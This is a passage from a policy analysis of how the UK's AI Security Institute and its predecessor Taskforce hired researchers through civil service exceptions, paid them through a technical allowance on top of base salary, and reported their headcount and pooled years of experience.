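DSIT could have given anyone paid less than £97,000 a temporary appointment of up to two years without asking the Commission. It would have had to make a case for each person paid more than that. The Commission received 403 requests from across government in 2023–24, of which 55% were for secondments and 38% for temporary appointments, but these totals do not show how many concerned the Taskforce.

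A class approval lets a department make several exceptions of one type before it knows whom it will appoint. The Commission says AISI approached it about the problem in 2024, so class approvals cannot explain the 2023 hires. The first researchers must have joined under rules that had been in force since 2018, so another department could have hired the same way.

### "Temporary (not fair and open)"

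AISI openly used exceptions in 2024. Its advert for a senior research scientist, which closed on 28 August, listed the contract type as "Temporary (not fair and open)", with a secondment or, for existing civil servants, a loan as alternatives. The job would last 12 to 24 months, and applicants had to be able to stay for at least a year and work at least four days a week. The advert for an interface designer had the same closing date and conditions but also listed an ordinary fixed-term contract.

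The public advert for the research job included the phrase "not fair and open", which is odd, especially given how demanding the selection process was. Applicants sent a CV and a statement of up to 500 words answering the Taskforce's old question about the most important technical projects for the government. They could then expect some or all of a coding test, a take-home technical test and four interviews.

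AISI did not have to compare all the applicants before choosing one. It assessed applications as they arrived and could close the vacancy early. An open competition can also consider people on a rolling basis, but the department must not end up choosing anyone who did worse than a candidate it rejected. Under an exception, AISI could hire a strong candidate in June without waiting to see whether a better one applied in August.

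Departments can also fill fixed-term posts through open competition. The June 2024 advert for senior software engineers offered contracts of 18 to 24 months and had nearly the same tests and interviews, but it stated that the department recruited through fair and open competition. The number of AISI staff on fixed terms is therefore a poor guide to how many joined by exception.

DSIT said in its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request that it had appointed 13 people by exception in July 2024 and three between 1 and 30 August. It described this as typical and said that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for AISI, whose skills were "not currently available to the Civil Service".

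A second disclosure, also titled *Response* (DSIT, 2024), breaks down the appointments between 4 July and 19 August by job. Its table lists 15 people, although the accompanying text gives the total as 14. Five were AISI technical staff, and the others included a telecoms policy manager, a private secretary and two summer interns. A third is perhaps less than "many" suggests, but AISI was the largest group, and five recruits in under seven weeks was a lot for an institute with just over 30 technical researchers in May.

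Four of the five were senior executive officers, a middle-ranking grade, and one was at Grade 7, the next grade up. DSIT could approve appointments at those grades itself, as long as allowances did not take their pay over the Pay Band 2 minimum. The disclosure does not include their pay.

### Class approvals

As AISI hired more people above the threshold, applying to the Commission for each one became a problem. DSIT had to find a candidate, write a business case and wait for a decision, and a company could hire the candidate in the meantime. DSIT argued that AISI had an urgent strategic goal and needed skills it could not find elsewhere in government.

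The Civil Service Commission responded by piloting class approvals with AISI. It already had the power to exempt "classes of appointment", but it describes this use of the power as novel. A class approval covers a set number of appointments, so the department can make an offer when it finds a suitable researcher without seeking further approval. The Commission also gives bulk approvals, which cover a group of people the department has already named.

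The first approval covered only a small number of AISI recruits. The Commission set conditions, which it calls "guardrails", on the type of role and how AISI chose people. For example, candidates had to have both technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported on its appointments, and once the Commission was satisfied, the Commission expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make.

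Jade Leung has said the process let AISI "compete successfully" for sought-after specialists. Her comment appears in the Commission's own account of the pilot, which is written as a success story and gives no figures for the time saved. Other organisations have since used the same approach. The Commission issued ten class approvals in 2024–25, including one for Australians joining Britain's nuclear submarine programme and one for digital specialists on secondment to the Cabinet Office.

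The Commission's list for April to September 2025 contains 15 appointments that AISI made under its approval, although six are dated late October. All 15 were made under Exception 1 for 24 months, and they range from the head of alignment and the chief information security officer to research engineers with no management title. The other 18 appointments on the list, from programmes elsewhere in government, are all secondments, so AISI was the only body on it using class approvals to make temporary appointments. The true number of AISI appointments may be higher, because the list leaves out people whose names are confidential and anyone below the Pay Band 2 threshold.

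It is a little strange that so many two-year jobs were filled under an exception for temporary needs. In the summer of 2023 the Taskforce was preparing for a summit and its future was uncertain. By 2025 AISI was a permanent institute, and it will presumably need someone to lead its alignment work for more than two years. Exception 1 also covers urgent needs, and AI was still advancing quickly, so the appointments can be justified. But that argument weakens over time, because the institute has had longer to plan open competitions. The two-year limit also creates a problem when the terms run out.

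### Nationality, vetting and conflicts of interest

An exception removes only the need for a competition, so the civil service's nationality rules still apply. Most jobs are open to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain, and many Europeans who have settled there. Most American researchers would not qualify. AISI's 2024 adverts encouraged people who did not meet the rules to apply anyway, because AISI might be able to take them on secondment from their employer or another organisation. Secondment could therefore avoid both the nationality rules and the competition.

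Immigration was another obstacle. DSIT could not sponsor visas for software engineers hired through the June 2024 campaign. AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, now states that it can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Its other staff must still meet the civil service rules.

Some jobs also require security vetting. According to the careers page, applicants usually need to have lived in Britain for at least the past two years for a Counter Terrorist Check or Security Check, and ten years for Developed Vetting. A researcher who had just arrived from California might therefore be able to work on AISI's general research but not on projects that used secret material.

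Munby told MPs in December 2023 that DSIT had set up a dedicated process to check Taskforce recruits for conflicts of interest, so that it could bring them in quickly. She had reviewed every one of Hogarth's investments, and he had agreed to sell those relevant to the Taskforce at the value they had when he was appointed.

### The case against exceptions

Open competition guards against bias, as the Institute for Government explains. An exception lets a manager pick someone they already like and then write the justification. This is a danger for a unit that found many of its first researchers through friends and former colleagues. Anyone passed over would also struggle to object, because the Commission accepts complaints about competitions but not about exceptions.

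The objection became more pressing after Labour won the general election in July 2024. Civil Service World's *Appointments row* describes the controversy over civil service jobs that went to people with links to the party. One of these jobs was in DSIT, which had wanted to appoint Emily Middleton as a director general under Exception 4. She had previously worked for Labour on secondment from a consultancy.

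The department involved in the row was using the same exception to appoint AI researchers, although the row was not about AISI. Exception 1 has no test of expertise or political independence, so appointments under it depend heavily on the judgement of whoever approves them.

On 30 August Gisela Stuart, the First Civil Service Commissioner, announced a review of the exceptions that departments had approved for themselves since the start of July. In her letter to the heads of departments, Stuart (2024) cited "the importance of public trust in these appointments". The review, published in November, found 550 such exceptions in July and August, about half the number expected from the previous year's rate. The Commission was "largely satisfied" with how departments had handled them and found only two breaches of the Principles, both minor record-keeping failures at the Foreign Office.

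The review also found that some departments had used the full two years without explaining why they could not hold a competition sooner. Others had given little detail about how they found the person, or had justified an exception by citing their budgets. The Commission told departments to record why they could not hold a competition, how they had identified the person and what would happen to the job afterwards. It also asked them to have senior staff review each decision and to track their exceptions. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* reports that when the Commission checked progress from December 2025, about half of the organisations had carried out all the recommendations and the rest had carried out some.

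The review offers some reassurance, but it relied on departments' own reports, covered only two months and did not reconsider whether any individual should have got the job. In 2024–25 the Commission audited every organisation it regulates and found 234 breaches of its recruitment rules, up from 71 the year before, when it had relied more on departments to report their own breaches. The serious breaches included exceptions above the salary threshold that departments had made without permission. DSIT received a "fair" rating, the second of four grades, as did 19 of the other 38 organisations that had a full audit.

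The Commission does not often refuse a request. Of the 126 requests for new appointments at or above the Pay Band 2 threshold in 2024–25, it approved 114 as submitted and 12 in part, and rejected none. These figures are not evidence that approval is very hard to get, though departments may be dropping weak cases before they apply.

AISI can answer the objection better than most organisations that use exceptions. Its candidates take technical tests, which are harder than interviews to pass on charm or connections, and its class approval lets it use the exception only if it interviews candidates. A slower competition might also have left it with weaker candidates, since the best researchers could have taken other jobs before it ended. But tests can show only that the person AISI hires is good, and without a full competition nobody can be sure that no better candidate was available.

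Outsiders can now check some of these appointments. Since October 2024 the Commission has published, every month instead of once a year, the exceptions it approves at or above the Pay Band 2 threshold, and it lists appointments under class approvals every six months. Departments do not have to publish the same details for exceptions they approve themselves below that threshold. The five AISI technical staff who joined in the summer of 2024 appear in the public record because of a freedom of information request to DSIT.

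## Paying above the civil service scale

An exception let DSIT hire a researcher without a competition, but it did not raise the researcher's pay. DSIT's Grade 6 pay for AI policy work was about £65,000 to £76,000, which would have attracted few people with an offer from an AI company. DSIT did not change the pay scale, but paid its technical staff a second sum on top of their salaries.

### Base salary and allowance

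AISI pays technical staff a base salary within the range for a civil service grade, plus a technical talent allowance. These names seem to confuse applicants, because AISI explains on its careers page that they are "civil service terminology" and that staff can spend the allowance however they like.

AISI sorts these jobs into levels. The AI Safety Institute's 2024 advert for a research engineer offered £85,000 to £135,000, on a base of £42,495 at level 4 and £68,770 at level 6. DSIT also advertised for software engineers that year, starting at level 3, and the AI Safety Institute's advert for a senior research scientist supplies a figure for level 5. Together they give the lowest package at levels 3 to 5 and the highest at level 6:

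| Level | Package | Base salary | Allowance | Allowance as share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000 | £35,720 | £29,280 | 45% |
| 4 | £85,000 | £42,495 | £42,505 | 50% |
| 5 | £105,000 | £54,710 | £50,290 | 48% |
| 6 | £135,000 | £68,770 | £66,230 | 49% |

The base salary for level 6 fell within DSIT's Grade 6 range, so an engineer could hold about the same rank as a policy official and earn roughly twice as much.

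New recruits had little room to negotiate because, according to the 2024 adverts, they should expect the minimum base salary for their pay band. Any flexibility had to come from the allowance. By April 2025, differences in the allowance meant that packages could vary by £10,000 within each level from 3 to 6, according to an advert on the job board Jobijoba.

### Why DSIT used an allowance

The government does not seem to have published its reasons for choosing an allowance over a new pay scale, but one was probably that a pay scale covers everyone in a grade. To attract a few dozen researchers through base pay, DSIT would have had to give large raises to many other people or create separate grades for the researchers. In December 2023 Sarah Munby told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that DSIT had a little over 2,000 staff, about 120 of them in teams that worked only on AI.

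Either change might also have needed permission from outside the department. Under the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service pay remit guidance 2024 to 2025*, a department needed approval from Cabinet Office and Treasury ministers if changes to its pay bill raised pay costs by more than 5%. Allowances also count towards the pay bill, but paying thirty researchers the largest level 6 allowance would have cost only about £2 million a year, or 2% of the £100 million that the Taskforce started with.

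There was also a precedent in the Digital and Data Pay Framework, which dates from about 2020 and lets departments pay extra to people in certain digital jobs. Civil Service World reported in May 2024 that the maximum extra was £10,000 a year and that the government was recalculating the rates to keep up with the market.

The Home Office's *Pay Framework Allowance (PFA)* describes one department's version. Recruits from outside the civil service start at the bottom of their pay band and receive an allowance that depends on their grade and a skills assessment. The allowance is not part of their contract and does not count towards their pension. The amounts are modest. According to the Home Office's *What is the Recruitment Retention Allowance (RRA)?*, a Grade 6 systems architect with the top skill rating ("Guru") can receive £12,000.

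Senior civil servants can get more. Civil Service World's *Government digital profession given licence to offer £45k a year extra* describes a "pivotal role allowance" of £10,000 to £30,000 and a pilot scheme that raised the limit for ten important digital jobs. The £45,000 in the headline is still well below the £66,230 that AISI offered to engineers who might not manage anyone.

AISI therefore paid an allowance like the standard one but without its limits. In its adverts from 2025 onwards, including *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* on IT Jobs Watch, AISI says these jobs fall outside the standard framework because they require "in-depth technical expertise in frontier AI safety, robustness and advanced AI architectures". That fairly describes a research scientist's job but fits the software engineers less well. DSIT's 2024 advert offered them the same maximum of £135,000 without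 requiring extensive experience with foundation models. The more likely reason is that AISI could not hire enough good engineers for £10,000 above the normal scale.

The government has since tried to improve its standard offer by approving an updated pay framework for all departments in March 2025, according to *Digital, data and AI specialists*. It expected departments to fund this by spending less on outside suppliers. Early 2025 job listings from Government Digital & Data include a technical architect role at the Ministry of Defence with a possible allowance of up to £15,300. Another listing is for a lead engineer at i.AI, a government unit that builds AI tools for public services, with a salary of £67,126 to £103,924.

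### Who had to approve the pay

Someone must have approved allowances this large, but neither the Treasury nor the Cabinet Office appears to have published the decision. The general rules do show when DSIT needed a minister's permission for an individual's pay.

The £150,000 threshold for a Treasury minister's approval included allowances but not normal employer pension contributions, according to HM Treasury's *Guidance for approval of senior pay* (2023). The Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, made the decision. The department's Permanent Secretary and minister had to approve the case first. The department then had to allow at least three weeks for the Treasury's decision, a long wait for a candidate when the whole team had 19 weeks to prepare for a summit.

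AISI's highest advertised package in 2024 was £135,000, probably set deliberately below the £150,000 threshold for needing a Treasury minister's approval of an individual's pay. DSIT could still need the Civil Service Commission's approval for a package that size if it was appointing an engineer by exception.

Under the guidance, a department could also ask the Treasury for a "delegation", which allowed it to make a set number of appointments above the threshold without separate approval for each person. One of the guidance's examples is an organisation that has to hire several senior people quickly and can show that the usual process is a serious burden. The Treasury would normally limit each package to £300,000 or the pay of the organisation's chief executive, whichever was lower. A delegation would have suited the Taskforce well in the summer of 2023, but there is no public sign that DSIT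 asked for one.

### The pension on a £135,000 package

An engineer at the top of level 6 in 2024 received £68,770 in base salary and £66,230 in allowance. Only the base salary counted towards the engineer's pension.

The advert gave the average employer contribution as 27% of base salary, or about £18,600 a year. If the whole £135,000 had counted as base salary, the contribution would have been about £36,500. The allowance therefore saved DSIT almost £18,000 a year in pension contributions for this one engineer. That figure is only a rough measure of what the engineer lost, because the civil service scheme pays a pension linked to earnings instead of building up a pot of money for each member.

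The rule has applied since at least early 2024. In the research engineer advert, DSIT said it would contribute £11,473 for someone on £85,000, which is 27% of the £42,495 base. A few months earlier, The Stack's *Britain wants Talent* described an AISI job with a base of £54,710 and a pension contribution of just over £14,000, which fits the same formula.

The Institute for Government estimates that, for most officials, the civil service pension closes about half the gap with private-sector pay. AISI's engineers benefited much less, since a contribution of £18,600 is only 14% of a £135,000 package.

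That may not have put anyone off, since a 28-year-old on a two-year contract might well prefer money now to a pension in the 2060s. But people comparing offers needed to know that the 27% pension contribution applied to only half their pay, and DSIT left the words "of the base salary" out of its software engineer advert.

### Pay outside AISI in 2023 and 2024

The Stack compared AISI's packages with average civil service pay in London, which it put at about £39,000 in early 2024. A level 4 engineer earned more than twice that, and someone at the top of level 6 earned about three and a half times as much. The average includes junior administrative staff, so the comparison with a Grade 6 official is fairer.

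Pay at the AI companies is harder to establish because they seldom published it. The Stack found that OpenAI and DeepMind advertised "competitive" pay without giving figures. It instead cited a 2018 New York Times report that OpenAI was paying researchers more than $1 million, or about £800,000 at early 2024 exchange rates. That is nearly six times AISI's highest advertised package, but the report was old by then and the figure is unlikely to reflect an ordinary engineer's pay.

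More recently, in September 2023, Hogarth told the Lords that companies were offering candidates ten times as much. He had a reason to emphasise how hard his job was, and he was describing people whom companies particularly wanted to keep. Still, according to both sources, the allowance fell far short of matching the pay of the most sought-after researchers.

The allowance probably made more difference to candidates from outside the frontier companies. For many university researchers £85,000 would have been a raise, and £105,000 was a respectable salary for an experienced software engineer in London. These people could join without a large pay cut, and AISI needed many of them. It still had to rely on its mission to recruit from the frontier companies.

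Ellie O'Shea, a recruiter quoted by The Stack, suggested that staff also benefit from getting security clearance in a government job, because they can then ask later employers for higher salaries. That is true of defence contractors and security firms, but it probably mattered little to a researcher who planned to return to OpenAI.

### What the leaders earned

Hogarth worked unpaid as chair and had sold the stake in Anthropic that he held as an early backer. He told The New York Times (in an article reprinted by Malaysia's The Star) that with a mortgage to pay, this "wasn't a trivial decision at all". A government can hardly plan its recruitment around people who can afford to do that.

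The best public evidence on the other leaders' pay is *Salaries of senior public officials in post as at 30 September 2025*, a government list that mostly covers people earning £174,000 or more. It lists Geoffrey Irving at £230,000 to £234,999. He was a deputy director, the lowest Senior Civil Service grade, but he was in the same pay band as the head of the armed forces and earned at least £50,000 more than DSIT's Permanent Secretary, who was on £174,000 to £179,999.

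Irving is the only AISI leader among the department's own entries. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, is not listed, so she either earned less than £174,000 or worked on terms that excluded her from it. The list does not show how much of Irving's pay was an allowance, or what he earned when he started in April 2024.

A Treasury minister presumably approved Irving's package, since it was so far above the threshold. Such approvals do not seem especially hard to get. In *Public Sector*, an answer to a parliamentary question, the then Chief Secretary reported that the Treasury had rejected only three senior pay cases outright since July 2024 (Murray, 2025). HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) states that the controls exist to add scrutiny and do not cap pay. DSIT could therefore pay an exceptional researcher a great deal, but it had to make a special case for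 each one, which slows hiring.

The same list shows what DSIT might have paid through a separate body. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious scientific projects, belongs to DSIT but is outside the civil service. Its chief technology officer earned £260,000 to £264,999, and three of its programme directors earned between £180,000 and £204,999. The agency contributes only 5% to their pensions, so it has gone further than AISI in replacing pension contributions with cash pay. The government gave up this freedom over pay and pensions by keeping the Taskforce inside the civil service.

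### A ceiling that barely moved

AISI's highest advertised package was £135,000 in early 2024. By April 2025 it had added a level 7 at £145,000, which was still the maximum in an advert it published in August 2026. The ranges for levels 3 to 6 had not changed since April 2025.

Base salaries rose over this period, but recruits were paid no more, because AISI cut the allowance at every level by the amount the base had risen. At level 6 the base rose by £5,835, from £68,770 to £74,605, and the allowance fell by £5,835. A new level 6 engineer in August 2026 could therefore still earn no more than £135,000. The engineer did get a better pension, because the base was larger and the contribution rate had risen to 28.97%. On these figures DSIT would contribute about £21,600 a year, compared with £18,600 in 2024.

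The need for Treasury approval no longer explains the ceiling on AISI's pay. In July 2025 the Treasury raised its approval threshold from £150,000 to £174,000 (Markson, 2025, *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval*). AISI could then have added almost £29,000 to its top package without sending individual cases to the Chief Secretary, but a year later it had not done so. The original agreement on the allowance may have set its own limit, or DSIT may not have wanted to widen the pay gap with its other staff.

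By 2026 the government was offering more than AISI's ceiling for at least two other jobs in AI:

| Job | Date | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI technical staff below the senior leaders | August 2026 | Up to £145,000 |
| AI innovation director, Cabinet Office | July 2026 | Up to £163,000 |
| Director general for AI, DSIT | February 2026 | Up to £174,000 |

The director's job is to promote and track the use of AI across departments, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026). Ollie Ilott had been doing the director general's job on an interim basis since August 2025, according to Dunton's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* (2026). Both are senior management posts, so higher pay is to be expected. But a researcher at AISI who wants to earn more has to become a senior leader, which companies do not generally require of their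 best researchers.

Meanwhile, pay at the companies moved much further ahead. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that many AISI staff had given up packages worth several million dollars. Much of the difference comes from shares, which a government department cannot offer. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and the newspaper reported that it might soon be worth $900 billion. Shares worth $20,000 at the first valuation would be worth $4.5 million at the second, before dilution from new investment. Someone who turned down an Anthropic job in the summer of 2023 to join the Taskforce may have given up far more than either side realised.

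### Different pay for colleagues

The allowance also created large differences in pay inside DSIT. Policy officials worked with researchers on the same problems, and AISI depended on the officials to get its findings used. But an official who had become an expert on AI policy could get the allowance only by moving to a technical job. Some people reasonably thought this unfair, although paying everyone the same would have left AISI without engineers.

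The allowance also makes it expensive for researchers to move elsewhere in government. A level 6 engineer who took an ordinary policy job at the same grade would presumably lose the allowance, which is nearly half their pay. That is unfortunate, because moving people between teams is one way to spread technical knowledge beyond a central unit.

Advertised base salaries were inconsistent even among the technical staff. Two of the 2024 adverts had the same closing date and the same maximum of £135,000, but the base was £54,710 for the senior research scientist and £68,770 for the level 6 research engineer. If both figures were right, employer pension contributions would have differed by about £3,800 a year between two people with the same take-home pay. The scientist's advert may have given the lower of two bases.

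DSIT cannot easily fix all this on its own. The Cabinet Office's *Civil service pay remit guidance 2025 to 2026* let departments propose larger changes to their pay systems, but only through a business case to the Cabinet Office and Treasury. According to Civil Service World's *Civil servants to get 3.5% pay rise*, the Cabinet Office would not consider cases for pay based on capability or performance for 2026–27, but was interested in ideas for later.

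In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) was still recruiting an official to work on pay, through a job advert titled *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*. The official would develop "non-standard reward approaches", lead work on the technical allowance and retention, and prepare the case for individual senior salaries. The advert listed these as top priorities for the institute's director and chief technology officer. The job paid £44,620, about £26,000 less than the allowance alone for a level 7 researcher.

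## Counting the team: pooled experience and headcount

Once the Taskforce could appoint and pay researchers, Hogarth had to show the Prime Minister and the public that they were arriving. He published the number of technical researchers and, less commonly for a government department, their combined years of experience in frontier AI. Most of the figures below come from his progress reports, and the rest come from statements to Parliament and later job adverts.

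| Date | Pooled years of frontier AI experience | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| Early September 2023 | Over 50 | 10 |
| Mid-October 2023 | Not published | 14 |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | Not published |
| January to early February 2024 | 168 | 23 |
| 20 May 2024 | Not published | Over 30 |
| End of 2024 | Not published | Not published (target: 50–60) |
| June 2026 | Not published | Over 100 "technical staff" |

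The October headcount comes from a written answer to Parliament, in which DSIT said it had 14 AI researchers as part of the Taskforce and intended to hire more. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, reproduces the answer without a date. It probably dates from around mid-October, because the question has a lower reference number than one from 20 October in Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023).

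The February figure could count either the whole team or only new hires. Hogarth wrote that AISI had "onboarded 23 technical researchers" and aimed to grow to a team of 50 to 60, which reads like a total. But the summary on AISI's website, *Third progress report*, refers to 23 "new researchers" since October. It was much more likely the total. If all 23 had joined the 14 already there, the team would have had up to 37 people in February, and AISI would have grown very little, if at all, by the time it announced "over 30" in May.

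### A measure without definitions

The Frontier AI Taskforce introduced the pooled measure almost as an aside in its September report, which announced over 50 years of combined experience and added that, "if this is our metric" for the state's ability in frontier AI, it had grown by an order of magnitude in 11 weeks. By 30 October the Taskforce was describing the measure as a promise to hold itself accountable. In February Hogarth called it the institute's "core KPI", or main performance indicator.

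None of these reports defines "frontier" or explains what counts as a year. Nitarshan Rajkumar came from a PhD, so his three years presumably included doctoral research. If so, a professor's total might start with their doctorate, many years before anyone had built a large language model. In its November 2023 policy paper, DSIT acknowledged that "frontier AI" was a contested term and gave a working definition of it as the cutting edge of the technology, which moves every year. Someone who built the best image recognition system of 2013 was at the cutting edge then, but had not necessarily worked on anything like the models the Taskforce had to test.

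In February 2024, Hogarth credited Geoffrey Irving with 8 years in machine learning. Later that year, Irving wrote that he had worked on AI and machine learning for 10. The figures could both be right, since it is often unclear when a research career began. But the same proportional difference for everyone on the team would have raised the total from 168 years to 210.

The reports are no clearer about who was counted. The October report described the June baseline as one researcher "employed full time by the department". Several people the Taskforce later announced would not have met that strict test. Yarin Gal and Rumman Chowdhury kept other jobs, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang were due to come on secondment, and Irving did not start until two months after AISI announced him.

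The October report presented the team's 150 years of pooled experience as evidence that the Taskforce had "tripled the capacity" of its research team. Capacity depends on how many hours people work as well as on what they know. Counting a part-time professor's experience in full makes some sense as a measure of knowledge, because Gal's part-time hours did not reduce what he knew. But a professor with 20 years in the field adds as much to the total as ten recent graduates with two years each, and cannot do the work of ten people. Building AISI's first tests took thousands of hours, according to Ilott and Leung in *Our First Year*, the institute's anniversary post of November 2024.

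### Do the two series fit together?

Dividing the team's pooled years of experience by its headcount gives the average per person, if both figures cover the same people. On that basis, the average was five years in early September 2023 (50 years across ten people) and about 7.3 years in early 2024 (168 years across 23 people). Both are plausible for a team that mixed professors with recent PhD graduates.

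The October figures are much harder to believe. Dividing 150 years of experience by 14 researchers gives an average of 10.7 years, more than double the September average. To reach that total, the four researchers who joined after early September would have had to bring 100 years between them, an average of 25 each.

The Taskforce may have hired more people in the second half of October, after DSIT had answered the question. If it had 20 researchers by 30 October, the ten who had joined since September would have needed an average of ten years' experience, which is possible if most of them were senior. But the Taskforce would have had to hire six people in about two weeks, then grow by only three in the next three months.

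More likely, the 150 years included people whom DSIT did not count among its 14 researchers, such as part-time advisers and secondees. The same report credits the "research team and partners" with hundreds of published papers, so the Taskforce combined its own staff with outsiders at least once when describing its strength. If it did so here, the growth from 3 to 150 years compares one full-time employee with a much more loosely defined group.

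Pooled experience grew by 200% in the seven weeks or so to 30 October but by only 12% after the summit, between November and January, even though headcount rose by 64%, from 14 to 23, between mid-October and early February. Either the newcomers were much more junior, or experienced people were leaving, or AISI had started to count more strictly. David Krueger and Chowdhury both left in this period, but Hogarth did not say whether he had subtracted their years.

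Some of the 12% increase may not have come from hiring. Twenty people who stay in their jobs for three months gain five years of experience between them, so if AISI updated everyone's years each time, over a quarter of the 18-year increase could have come from time passing. If the new total already included Irving, he alone added another 8 years.

### From frontier AI to "AI safety"

On 4 December 2023 a government speaker, apparently the minister, told the House of Lords that there had been three years of "PhD-level experience in AI safety" in "senior officialdom" when the Taskforce began, and that there were now 150 years. These figures come with no definition, so they are easy to misquote. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces the exchange.

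The speaker used the Taskforce's numbers but described them differently. Frontier AI research includes making models more powerful, and many people who have done that have never worked on AI safety, which is about preventing harm. The progress reports did not claim that all 150 years were at PhD level, and most of the researchers were not senior officials in any ordinary sense. The speaker also suggested that Britain probably had more AI safety researchers working for its government than any other country. That may well have been true, but the 150-year figure could not support it, because no other government had published a comparable one.

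The description of the baseline also changed. It was one "frontier AI researcher" in September 2023, one such researcher "employed full time" in October, and "one AI researcher" in the AI Security Institute's May 2024 report. The last version makes DSIT's starting point look worse than the first, because the first would still have been true if DSIT had employed other AI researchers in June 2023 who did not work on frontier AI.

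### The case for pooling years

The pooled measure still had advantages. The Taskforce published it three times in five months, when it could have only named its famous recruits. It had also committed itself to the measure before it knew the later results. The September report introduced the measure and the first result together, so only the October and February figures were a test of it. Hogarth reported the February figure even though it was unimpressive next to October's.

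Pooled experience also captured seniority, which headcount misses. A team that loses a professor and hires a graduate has the same headcount but is less able to design a new test or argue with a company about the results. A manager who wanted to reach a headcount target quickly could fill the team with junior staff, but the slow rise in pooled experience would make this visible. The team's experience was also more relevant than its size to Eric Schmidt's complaint that government lacked expertise.

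The government probably also cited pooled experience because "150 years" sounded much more impressive than "14 researchers", particularly in October 2023, two days before a summit with the heads of companies that employed hundreds.

The Taskforce could have fixed these problems fairly easily by defining a year of experience, counting only people who had started work, and publishing the number of full-time equivalent researchers (which counts two half-time staff as one) next to the total. Adding the median experience would have shown whether a few veterans accounted for most of the years. A government repeating the exercise should do this from the first report, because earlier figures can't be compared with later ones if the definition changes.

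AISI stopped publishing its researchers' combined years of experience. The May 2024 report gives the headcount but omits this total, which Hogarth had called the core KPI three months earlier. AISI did not explain the omission. It may not have been hiding bad news, since 30 researchers with the same average experience as before would have had about 220 years between them, an increase of roughly 30%.

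The structure of the May report suggests a more innocent explanation for the missing KPI. Hogarth put the hiring under the heading "First, we built state capacity" and followed it with a section on test results and software called "and now we ship". It is reasonable to judge an institute by its work once it has work to show. But the report still included the headcount, so it could have included the KPI too. Anyone following the KPI was left with a series that ended in January 2024.

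### About three researchers a month

The headcounts are rough but good enough to calculate how fast the team grew. The rates below are net of departures, with "over 30" counted as 30 and "over 100" as 100.

| Period | Technical researchers | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 to February 2024 | 1 to 23 | 2.9 |
| February to May 2024 | 23 to 30 | 2.0 |
| May to December 2024, to meet the target | 30 to 50–60 | 2.7 to 4.1 |
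| May 2024 to June 2026 | 30 to 100 | 2.9 |

The team grew slightly faster than average before the summit. It added 13 researchers from June to mid-October, a little over three a month, and nine from mid-October to early February, about 2.4 a month. These differences are small, and a couple of people starting a week earlier or later would change them noticeably. There is no sign of the collapse in growth after the summit that the pooled figures seem to show.

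When Hogarth announced the target of 50 to 60 researchers in February 2024, AISI needed to add 27 to 37 people in just under 11 months, or between 2.5 and 3.4 a month. It had averaged 2.9 a month until then, so it could meet the target by growing at about the same rate. The target was sensible and more modest than the tone of the progress reports might suggest. But growth slowed in the spring, and by late May AISI needed to add three or four researchers a month to meet it.

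Growth may have slowed in the spring because AISI was by then advertising more of its jobs in the usual way, which takes longer, and because the researchers who were easiest to persuade had presumably joined already. AISI may also have had 35 researchers in May and rounded down, in which case growth had not slowed.

### Did AISI reach 50 to 60 by the end of 2024?

There is no published headcount for the end of 2024, so nobody outside the government can be sure whether AISI met its target. The anniversary post by Ilott and Leung, published weeks before the deadline, gives the number of models AISI had tested (16) but not the size of the team or the target. TIME's long profile of the institute in January 2025 has no headcount either.

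Organisations that hit a public target usually mention it, so the silence is weak evidence that the target was missed. The evidence is weak partly because Labour was now in power, and its ministers had little reason to celebrate a promise made under Rishi Sunak.

Other evidence suggests that AISI came close. DSIT's answer to a freedom of information request listed five AISI technical staff appointed by exception between 4 July and 19 August 2024. That is about 3.3 a month, which is within the range AISI needed. The figure excludes anyone who joined through an open competition, but it also doesn't subtract anyone who left, and a rate measured over less than seven weeks may not have held for the whole year.

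The longer trend gives almost the same answer. If the team grew at a steady rate from 30 in May 2024 to 100 in June 2026, it had about 51 researchers at the end of 2024. That would just meet the target, but the estimate could easily be wrong by ten in either direction, because AISI may have hired slowly in 2024 and quickly in 2025, or the reverse. AISI probably finished the year near the bottom of its target range, and might have missed it.

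AISI later passed the target. Adam Beaumont (2025), then its director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had grown that year, again without giving a number. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute claimed "over 100 technical staff" and the world's largest government technical team working on AI safety and security in *Director AISI*, an advert for its next director. Its website also gives "100+".

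The 2026 figure may slightly overstate the number of researchers, because "technical staff" could include people such as security engineers, whom AISI might not have called technical researchers in 2024. Even if a fifth of the technical staff were in such jobs, 80 researchers would remain, well above the old target.

The Taskforce also had a more ambitious plan. In September 2023, when it had about ten researchers, it wrote that it would scale up the team "by another order of magnitude", but it set no date. The figure shows that AISI had done this by June 2026, less than three years later, mainly by adding about three people a month. Hiring during the sprint before the summit was only a little faster.

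### Researchers, institute staff and AI officials

Much larger headcounts also circulate, because technical researchers are only some of the people who work on AI in DSIT. AISI has its own policy and operations staff, and DSIT has separate teams that write AI policy. Comparing headcounts of different groups can therefore give a misleading picture of how fast the team grew.

In December 2023, when AISI had perhaps 20 researchers, Sarah Munby told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that about 120 people worked in dedicated AI teams. Her figure excluded people in other teams, such as online safety, who spent much of their time on AI. Ten weeks later Saqib Bhatti, answering for DSIT, put the AI Policy Directorate and AISI together at "roughly 200 officials". According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), these officials included teams for regulation, strategy,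 British AI capability and international engagement, and ten people who worked on the government's register of AI risks. AISI's 23 researchers made up about one in nine of the 200.

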